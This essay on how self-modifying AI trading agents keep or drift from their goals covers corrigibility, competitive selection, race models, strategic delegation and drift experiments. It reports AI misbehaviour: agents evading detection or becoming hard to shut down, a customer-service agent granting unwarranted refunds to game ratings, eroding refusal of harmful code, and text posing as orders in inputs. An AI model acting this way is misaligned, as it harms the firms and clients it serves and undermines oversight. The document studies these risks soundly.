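Defenders of corrigibility reply that accepting corrections through one channel does not mean accepting them from anyone. In one of Hudson's experiments, agents were meant to accept shutdown signals from an authorised source and disable those from another. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while those trained in other ways almost never did. Holtman suggests that the firm regularly send the agent a digitally signed message allowing it to keep its present goal. If the messages stop, the agent responds as if its stop button had been pressed. An outsider could therefore halt the agent by blocking the messages, but could not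 redirect it that way.

Language-model agents are harder to protect because instructions and data both reach them as text. A news article could include a sentence that looks like an order from the compliance department. The firm should therefore have ordinary code check the signature on a correction, rather than rely on the language model to judge whether the correction is genuine.

Someone could still steal the signing key, which would make a corrigible agent easier to misuse than one that guarded its goal. But the firm could revoke the key and restore the old goal through a backup channel. If an agent guards a goal that was wrong from the start, the firm may have no way to correct it.

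## The view that competition decides which modifications survive

Even a firm that can correct its agent may not want to. If the agent's latest edit to itself raised profits, the firm has little reason to look for faults in it, and competitors have an incentive to copy it. Some economists, biologists and AI researchers therefore study the whole population of agents, in which firms keep some versions and drop others. They argue that, in the long run, this selection shapes agents' goals more than designers' intentions do.

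### How selection works without anyone intending it

The argument has four steps:

1. Agents differ, for example in how much weight they give to risk.
2. New versions resemble the ones they came from, because firms edit, copy or imitate existing agents.
3. Firms keep and copy profitable agents more often than unprofitable ones.
4. Traits that raise profit therefore become more common, whatever anyone wanted.

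The first three steps are the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes. Suppose half the trading agents in a market give risk a weight of 2, and the other half are bolder and give it a weight of 1. In calm years the bolder agents earn more, so in each round firms make three copies of a bold agent for every two of a cautious one. The average weight falls from 1.5 to 1.4 in the first round. After ten rounds, about 98% of agents use a weight of 1, although no agent has changed its goal.

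The Price equation, a standard formula in evolutionary biology, separates this effect from changes within each agent. Let z be an agent's risk weight, w the number of copies firms make of it, w̄ the average of w, and Δz the difference between the copies' weight and the original's. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term measures selection between agents, and the second measures how agents change as they pass on their traits. In the example, the first term is −0.125/1.25 = −0.1 and the second is zero. Goal preservation affects only the second term. Even if every agent in the market met the conditions of the theorem for realistic agents, the goals in use could shift because firms would choose between agents.

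Selection can also happen inside one firm. An updater that tries ten edits and keeps the one with the best backtest selects for whatever raises the backtest score.

### From firms to minds to AI agents

Economists developed the argument to explain firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian pointed out that managers facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice will maximise profit. Firms that happen to make money survive and others imitate them, so the surviving practices look well chosen even if some arose by luck. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites Alchian for the point that selection works on those who are unaware of it. In the paper's simulated market, charging for text was enough to produce inaccurate agents.

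Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter extended the idea in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They compared a firm's routines, its regular ways of working, to genes. A firm tends to keep a routine while profits are high enough and to search for a new one when profits fall. An agent's prompt is a kind of written routine, and a firm can copy it far more easily than the habits of a trading desk.

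The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, whether competition could eliminate things that people value. He imagined minds that could be copied and modified. If play or art used up resources without helping a mind compete, minds that gave them up could come to dominate, even if each change was voluntary. Bostrom thought only global coordination could reliably prevent this.

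Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the argument to AI agents that companies build and use. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise guide that development. He also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has any intentions.

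In his main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options. If an illegal practice earns $3 million a year and carries a 10% yearly chance of a $12 million fine, it adds $1.8 million a year on average, so the agent with the weaker limit earns more. If an agent weakened its own limit in this way, the edit would probably pass an acceptance test based on profit.

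Hendrycks expects other harmful traits to spread for similar reasons. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An agent that staff have built into their daily work is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to remain in use. This would work against corrigible agents, since an agent that is easy to stop is also easy to replace.

However, extra options are valuable only to an agent that uses them well. SEVerA's agents, for instance, did better with contracts than without. Competition would not remove a limit that costs the firm nothing or improves results. The argument is strongest for limits that protect others, such as the firm's clients, because the firm bears the cost and others get most of the benefit.

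### The race to be first

Competition also affects how long firms spend on testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

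A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e measures hostility between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the result follows from a simple trade-off. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains about εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

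s = µ/(en)

At that level of safety, no team can do better by changing only its own level, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise.

The table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues' model with µ set to 1, so that capability can affect the race as much as safety does.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
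|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility both increase the risk. Teams are safest when they know least about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by cutting safety. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. The risk falls as µ rises, because a team then gains less by cutting safety. With µ at 2, two fully hostile teams that know no capabilities would take no risks.

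The model suits a race for one enormous prize better than competition between trading firms. It also assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, whereas Knight's losses fell mostly on Knight. If a losing firm instead keeps 1 − e even when the winner's agent fails, the same reasoning gives a risk of e − µ/n for firms that know no capabilities. For five firms, the risk falls from 60% to 30% when hostility is 0.5, but stays at 80% when hostility is 1. So the race is still dangerous if firms think falling behind would ruin them.

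### A rival that does not wait for tests

Suppose two firms' trading agents each produce one useful edit a week, and each edit adds $100,000 to yearly profit. One firm tests every edit for 13 weeks, while its rival installs edits at once. The careful firm's agent is always 13 edits behind, which costs the firm $1.3 million a year. If the rival also has a 5% chance each year of installing an edit that loses $50 million, and testing would have caught that edit, the rival loses an average of $2.5 million a year by not testing. The careful firm therefore does better by an average of $1.2 million a year.

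But that average would be hard to see. In any one year, 95% of firms that skip the tests avoid the big loss and earn $1.3 million more than the careful firm. After ten years, about 60% have still avoided it. The careful firm's manager would usually find these rivals ahead, and if firms copied their most profitable competitor, a practice that loses money on average could spread.

The rival's owners may also not bear the whole loss. If their firm has only $20 million of capital, they can lose at most $20 million, which averages $1 million a year. Skipping the tests then saves them more than it costs them, even on average, and creditors or clients bear the rest of the loss.

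A large firm could probably survive being $1.3 million a year behind. The pressure would be much stronger in strategies where the first firm to act takes nearly all the profit, which is closer to the race Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

### Breeding or wild evolution?

Boudry and Friederich (2025) make the best-developed criticism of Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI but deny that selfishness follows. They point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness because many breeders chose obedient dogs and stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. The result, in their view, depends on who controls reproduction and which traits they want. They call AI domesticated as long as people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. It would become feral if it started copying itself without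 supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition in that state would be dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders wanted vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI. They also argue that a self-improving system that understood its own design could plan its changes, so they see no reason for selection to become blind once people no longer control it. This argument resembles the view that a rational agent keeps its own goals, and both assume that the agent can foresee the effects of changing itself. A language-model agent that rewrites its prompt after a week of poor results is much less able to do so.

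The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in April 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI". They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They argue that some current methods are edging towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them and tests the result. Boudry (2026), in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents produce successors.

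The paper also objects that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify openly available models, later users may prefer agents that hold people's attention, and markets may reward a quick release over a safe one. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners had no central programme either. He argues that thousands of breeders with different tastes are less likely than a single breeder to produce one selfish type. If some of them produce harmful agents, he blames human aims such as profit, as with cigarettes.

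This answer counters the prediction that AI will seek to dominate people, but it does little to reassure a firm about drift. Slanted advice is just as bad for a client when a person's wish for profit caused the slant. In the example of the two risk weights, people chose which agent to copy every time, and caution still almost disappeared. The breeding comparison suggests that a firm will get the traits it selects for, but the problem remains that it selects with a proxy.

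The comparison is still useful because a breeder can change the selection criteria. AllPath's operator did this on a small scale by removing many of the agent's new rules. A firm can likewise refuse to copy a profitable agent if it examines the agent's methods and dislikes them.

### Can breeders see what they are breeding?

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with animals is that farmers selected for traits such as milk and wool, which did not affect their ability to manage the herd, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that selecting for cognitive ability makes systems better able to deceive people and escape control.

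Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example gives weak support because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can edit its own instructions and place orders has many more ways to affect whether people can control it.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare, catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry largely concedes this in *What Does AI Want?* but says that breeders always worked that way, choosing animals for thousands of years by looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics.

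Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeding made some potato varieties poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. A grower could discover such a mistake fairly soon, but a firm that chose a trading agent that takes large risks in calm years might not discover its mistake until a crash a decade later, so Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument about trading agents.

The institute's summary also warns that any imperfect attempt to control AI systems' reproduction will select for traits that help them escape control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 agents in a market contain harmful edits, and a standard test always catches 950 of them and never the other 50. After one round of testing, only the 50 remain. If firms then copy those agents, the number of harmful edits grows again and the test no longer finds any. Firms could slow this process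 by changing their tests from time to time and keeping some of them hidden from the updater.

Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but they disagree about how close AI has come to the dangerous kind of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a way to measure this. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. A firm could start by counting how many modifications take effect without a person's approval and how often its agents adopt instructions from other agents.

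### Reputation, liability and insurance

Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the expensive legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although some critics had expected competition between suppliers to lower its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not make a technology more dangerous if customers want safety, regulators demand it and the law makes firms pay for harm.

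They think AI could be harder to regulate because it has many more uses than a reactor, and so can fail in many more ways, and because engineers understand its inner workings less well. Another difference may matter more for firms' agents, which is that customers may not notice when they fail. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but the clients of Schwab's robo-adviser had no easy way to see that its cash allocations were costing them money. Reputation rewards reliability only as far as customers can observe it, and where they can't, it may reward the appearance of reliability, as Hendrycks fears.

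Markets can punish sudden trading losses quickly. Knight agreed to a takeover in December 2012, less than five months after its faulty trades. Other firms could learn from its failure, but only after Knight's shareholders had lost money.

Insurance could make careless firms pay for their risk before a disaster happens. In the earlier example, an insurer that ignored its own expenses would charge the firm that skips tests $2.5 million a year to cover the possible $50 million loss, and would charge the careful firm nothing for that risk. The careless firm would then earn $1.2 million a year less than the careful one, instead of earning more in most years and occasionally losing $50 million. Managers who copy the most profitable firm would then copy the careful one.

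Insurance works only if the insurer can tell the two firms apart. If it charged both the same premium, the careless firm would keep its $1.3 million advantage and no longer fear the loss, so insurance would make matters worse. An insurer would therefore need access to the log of modifications and test results. It would also have to cover what standard policies leave out. Liability also deters less when a firm has too little capital to pay for the harm it causes. Requiring firms to hold more capital or buy insurance would help.

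### What happened among AI developers in 2026

Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given AI companies strong incentives to make their models better aligned, meaning that the models do what people want. Newer models have scored better on alignment tests. But a company can improve its models' alignment and still find it costly to slow down when its rivals do not.

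Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral pause commitments. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

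A company has commercial reasons to give such an explanation, but the reasoning fits the race model, in which one team's best level of safety depends on what the others do. The decision also hurt Anthropic's reputation. In November the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the February decision as one reason. It is too early to tell whether this criticism will affect customers or investors enough to outweigh the advantage of not pausing.

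Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape a dangerous race by building trust, merging or agreeing to limits. However, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

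The suit may fail, since executives can express the same opinion without agreeing to anything. But if they did agree, a good motive might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

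Trading firms could face the same difficulty. If five of them agreed to test every modification for 13 weeks, none would fall behind the others, but a client could accuse them of conspiring to delay better products. Each firm's lawyers might advise against even discussing it. A regulator could require the 13-week test of all five without an agreement between them, much as RTS 6 imposes reviews in the EU, though firms outside its jurisdiction could still deploy modifications sooner.

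## The view that a firm can gain from an agent with a different goal

Competition affects which agents firms keep, and can also affect which goals firms give them. A firm that wants only profit may earn more by giving its agent a different goal, if rivals can see that goal and respond to it. Economists call this strategic delegation. The arguments that a rational agent keeps its own goals leave out this possibility. For example, Hibbard's proposition assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program.

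A player who has an agent play a game under irreversible instructions is committed to those instructions. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this use of agents to work Thomas Schelling published in 1956 and 1960. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the idea to competing firms and their managers. John Vickers (1985) and Steven Sklivas (1987) reached similar results.

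### Two firms that choose how much to sell

In Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner first sets a manager's incentives. The managers, who know each other's incentives, then decide how much to sell. Each manager maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

If α is below 1, the manager ignores part of the cost and behaves like a profit-seeker whose unit cost is α times the real one. A firm could get the same behavior from an AI agent by changing its objective.

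Suppose two firms sell the same product, and price minus unit cost, in dollars, equals 12 minus their total output in millions of units. If the rival sells q million units, a profit-seeking agent earns the most by selling (12 − q)/2 million units. When both agents seek profit, each sells 4 million units at a margin of $4 and earns $16 million.

Suppose one agent acts as though its unit cost were $2.40 lower than it is. It sells half of 14.4 − q, and the rival, knowing this, cuts back. The first agent then sells 5.6 million units and the rival 3.2 million. The margin falls to $3.20, so the first firm earns $17.92 million and the rival $10.24 million. If both agents act this way, each sells 4.8 million units at a margin of $2.40 and earns $11.52 million.

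The table shows both firms' profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B's agent seeks profit | B's agent acts as if costs were lower |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent seeks profit | 16 and 16 | 10.24 and 17.92 |
| A's agent acts as if costs were lower | 17.92 and 10.24 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by changing its agent's goal, whatever the other firm does, so both make the change and earn 28% less than if neither had. If only one firm then went back to a profit-seeking agent, it would earn even less, $10.24 million. Customers benefit because the price falls by $1.60.

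The $2.40 adjustment results from competition between the owners. A firm's best cost adjustment is one quarter of the difference between $12 and its rival's adjustment. If the rival makes no adjustment, the best choice is $3, which would bring in $18 million. When both owners respond to each other, they settle at $2.40. If the real unit cost is $10, an adjustment of $2.40 corresponds to an α of 0.76.

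An owner could instead order the agent to sell exactly 4 million units whatever happens. The rival could then gain nothing by looking aggressive, and both firms could keep their $16 million. But Fershtman and Judd point out that owners employ managers to respond to conditions the owners cannot foresee, and a fixed order prevents that.

The effect also weakens as the number of firms grows. In this example, the adjustment falls to about $1.07 with ten firms and $0.12 with a hundred. The effect should therefore matter little in a heavily traded share, but it could matter among a few dealers in an obscure bond.

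A self-modifying agent might make such a change without any instruction from its owner. If it sought profit and could foresee the rival's response, it would approve a successor that acted as though costs were lower, because it would expect profit to rise from $16 million to $17.92 million. A backtest would reject the same change because it would use past data, in which the rival sells 4 million units. Against that rival, the successor would sell 5.2 million units and earn only $14.56 million. Such a test would protect the original goal, but only because it ignores how rivals respond.

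### The direction reverses when firms compete on price

Fershtman and Judd prove that if firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, each owner wants a less aggressive manager. A manager who charges more encourages the rival to charge more too. Owners therefore set α above 1, so that managers act as though costs were higher than they are.

For example, suppose a firm's sales, in millions of units, equal 33 minus its markup in dollars plus half its rival's markup. If both firms use profit-seeking agents, each agent charges a markup of $22 and each firm earns $484 million. If one agent acts as though its unit cost were $3 higher, its firm earns about $486 million and the rival about $502 million. If both agents do so, each charges a markup of $24 and each firm earns $504 million.

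Both firms now gain, and their customers pay higher prices. Advisory firms that compete on fees are closer to this case than to the first one. Fershtman and Judd note that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal, because it would help the firms collude. Their scheme depends only on a firm's own profit and sales, so a regulator would find it harder to recognise as a way of keeping prices up.

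A firm therefore has to know how it competes before it can gain from giving its agent a different goal. Changing the goal in the wrong direction would make its rival more aggressive and lower the firm's own profit.

### A hidden goal does not deter anyone

In the first example, the altered goal raises the firm's profit only because the rival sells less. If the rival doesn't know about the change, it keeps selling 4 million units, as in the backtest, and any such change lowers the firm's profit.

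Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that contracts outsiders cannot see do not change the outcome if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions usually to fail. When they do, a term that an owner adds only to share risk or motivate the agent may also commit the agent in dealings with others. This exception probably matters less for AI agents, since software needs no pay for its effort and has no income to insure.

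Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, reply that the decision to delegate may be visible even when the contract is not. In their example, one player proposes a split of $6, either $5 for himself and $1 for the other player or the reverse. If the other player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Someone playing for herself would accept $1, so that is what she gets. Suppose instead that she pays a delegate to play for her. The proposer cannot read the contract, but he may reason that she would not pay for a delegate unless the contract required the delegate to reject $1. If so, he offers $5, and she gains if the delegate costs her less than $4.

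This argument assumes that the principal cannot secretly renegotiate the delegate's contract, and that hiring a delegate is costly and serves no other purpose. But firms use AI agents because the agents are fast and cheap, so a rival learns little from seeing that a firm has one.

### Why assured goal preservation has strategic value

For the firm to gain, the agent's goal must be hard to undo as well as visible to rivals. Suppose the rival has cut its output to 3.2 million units because it believes that the agent will act as though costs were lower. If the agent secretly went back to seeking profit, it would sell 4.4 million units and earn $19.36 million instead of $17.92 million. A rival that expected this would not cut its output, and both firms would earn $16 million.

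In this example, a firm that could prove to outsiders that its agent's goal will survive every modification would therefore earn $1.92 million more. A fixed core that an outside auditor had inspected might serve as proof. But if both firms could prove this, each would earn $4.48 million less than if neither could. So better methods of goal preservation could leave firms that compete on output worse off as a group.

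Commitment also conflicts with corrigibility. If the firm can change the agent's goal whenever it likes, rivals will expect it to do so when that becomes profitable. To commit, a firm has to give up some of its power to correct the agent, which it would need if the goal turned out to be wrong. For most firms, gaining $1.92 million on top of $16 million would not justify that risk.

### Changing a goal to resist blackmail

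One of Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation is the commitment to retaliate, which he credits to Carl Shulman. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this exception to promises, negotiation and blackmail. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Miller and colleagues expect that changing an agent's utility function will serve the original one better mainly when the agent cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe the function. They argue that others sometimes respond to the goal itself, in which case the agent could not get the same response by changing only its behaviour.

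Suppose a criminal threatens to publish a firm's trading plans, which would cost the firm $5 million, unless its agent pays $1 million. An agent that seeks profit would pay. It could declare in advance that it never pays, but the criminal would expect it to give in once the threat was real. If the agent instead changes its utility function to include a huge penalty for paying, and the criminal sees this, the threat becomes pointless.

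If the criminal doesn't see the change, or doesn't believe it, the agent refuses to pay and the firm loses $5 million. This assumes that the criminal then always makes the threat and carries it out if the agent refuses. The change is therefore worthwhile only if there is a more than 80% chance that the criminal sees and believes it.

The penalty is also hard to define. Miller and colleagues ask how blackmail differs from a café's refusal to give a customer a latte until the customer pays $3.95. An agent with a badly worded penalty might refuse to pay a supplier who threatens to stop deliveries.

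A series of such changes could reverse the original goal even if the agent approved each one. In one example, one agent wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that values the two products equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless both adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The first agent now wants fewer paperclips, the opposite of its original goal.

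The agent could have prevented this by including in its first change a rule to refuse any later change that was worse by its original goal. But Miller and colleagues point out that allies will trust an agent less if its old goal can still affect its new one. They also expect others to suspect that a hidden mechanism will later restore the old goal.

### An experiment with threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler way to handle threats in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the owner cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The owner of the business could make his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money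 instead, and if the agent refuses and the rival burns it, the owner is not harmed.

The agent must treat both threats alike, and the rival must believe that it does. The experiment tested only whether a language model would treat them alike, using 101 scenarios and four methods. A prompt that explained the surrogate goal did much worse than further training on example responses. A three-step procedure did about as well as training:

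1. The model decides whether a message contains a threat against the surrogate goal.
2. If so, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat.
3. In a fresh conversation that does not mention surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, and today's models may follow such a prompt more closely. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a firm can give an agent a precise new goal just by describing it. Precision matters less in the output example, where any cost adjustment below $6 raises profit against a profit-seeking rival.

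### When both sides choose tough agents

A firm might also give its agent a tougher goal for negotiations. Miller and colleagues consider two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call this a preference selection game, in which people choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. They warn of a race to the bottom, because people can choose an AI agent's goals more freely than a human negotiator's.

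Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements that could make such conflicts less harmful. In one example, both players lose 9 if neither backs down and gain 3 if both do. If only one backs down, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players agree in advance on joint actions and side payments that turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each player then loses 2 instead of 9 if neither backs down, the payoff of 1 becomes 3, the 3 becomes 4 and the 5 stays the same.

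Because the players' incentives keep the same pattern, they should play as they would have anyway, and neither can end up worse off. So they can accept the agreement even if they disagree about who would have backed down. But the agreement has to be binding, and competing firms would have to check that it was legal.

### Would rivals see a language-model agent's goal?

Language models can use an opponent's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models competed by submitting Python programs that could read each other before playing. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs, and models wrote programs that adapted to their opponents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the theory to players that can see only part of each other's programs, a situation closer to business.

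Most firms, however, have good reason to hide their agents' instructions, because a rival could exploit a known trading rule. Hadfield and Koh observe that the system prompts of commercial models are generally hidden. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to protect their owner's strategic interests when they exchange information with outsiders, which would make the agents' goals even harder to see.

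Publishing the prompt would not be enough either, because the agent's decisions also depend on its weights and memory. Hadfield and Koh cite research that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that people can steer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) goes further and models an owner who has to take the agent's reward rule as given, and who therefore could not use strategic delegation at all.

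Rivals might instead infer the goal from what the agent does. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's incentives through repeated dealings, but they assume that contracts seldom change. If an agent rewrites its prompt every week, its goal may change before rivals have worked it out.

Agents that learn from repeated play can respond to a rival's behaviour without knowing its goal. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that people who use such agents can generally gain by giving them false information. In the output example, a firm could leave its agent's goal unchanged and tell the agent that the unit cost is $7.60 instead of $10. A self-modifying agent might later find the real cost in the accounts and correct the figure, which would undo the commitment.

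A false report can also help for a simpler reason than commitment. Dube (2026) proves in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that, if everyone else's behaviour is fixed, an owner gains by misdescribing its aims to its agent exactly when the agent's response to an honest description is not the best one the owner could get from it. A firm that has to exaggerate its aversion to risk to get sensible trades therefore has a poorly aimed agent.

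Strategic delegation thus seems unlikely to explain much of what trading agents do in 2026. This explanation is more plausible where rivals buy their agents from the same supplier, since each then knows roughly what the other's agent will do. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a supplier could sell agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level. If two advisory firms used such agents, both could earn more from higher fees, and neither would have a reason to ask the supplier to change them.

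## Do agents drift from their objective as they modify themselves?

The views on assurance depend on different expectations about real agents. Omohundro expects a capable agent to reject any edit that would change its goal. People who want a fixed core or a correctable agent expect some harmful edits to get through, and supporters of statistical tests assume the harm would show up in the test scores. Researchers have begun to check whether agents drift from the intended objective in practice, and whether a firm would notice.

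### Drift in agents that do not edit themselves

Two sets of experiments measured drift in simulated stock trading, with agents that could not modify themselves. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a portfolio. Each agent's prompt set one aim, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and no share served both aims. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and stakeholders' emails that favoured the other aim but contained no order to switch.

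The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of an agent's budget invested in line with its objective. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plain prompt, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. All four models drifted much less when the prompt also called the objective their "one and only goal".

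Agents had more trouble switching goals in another test, where the prompt told them to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

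Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the agents' context, the text a model can read at once. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the period but replaced the agent's actions with random characters, drift increased with the number of such examples. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour.

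*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with seven newer models and model variants, which hardly drifted under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the objective. When the earlier agent had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. Many of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the setting.

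These experiments test inherited context and pressure over long runs, not self-modification. But a modified trading agent also inherits its predecessor's notes and trading log. If the predecessor took too much risk for a month, the successor might copy that behaviour even though the objective in its prompt has not changed.

Inherited context can also keep an agent from following a corrected objective. Menon and colleagues changed the objective in the prompt from profit to low emissions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A firm that corrects its agent by editing the prompt should therefore check that the agent's trades change too. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

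### Comparing agents before and after modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after they changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote notes on what had worked. With these notes in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When the researchers told the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, the rate recovered only to 66.9%. A firm would expect the agent to keep refusing such requests, so this decline is drift from the intended objective, even if the agent was still trying to complete its tasks.

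Another experiment produced something closer to a change of aim. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, storing its experiences, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The log showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began using refunds to earn high ratings at the firm's expense.

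By contrast, when models retrained themselves on tasks they generated, their safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps. A firm that reviewed its agent every few months might catch a gradual decline in time, but one misleading experience could change an agent's behaviour the day after a review. These long runs each used only one or two models, so they show that both patterns can occur but not how often.

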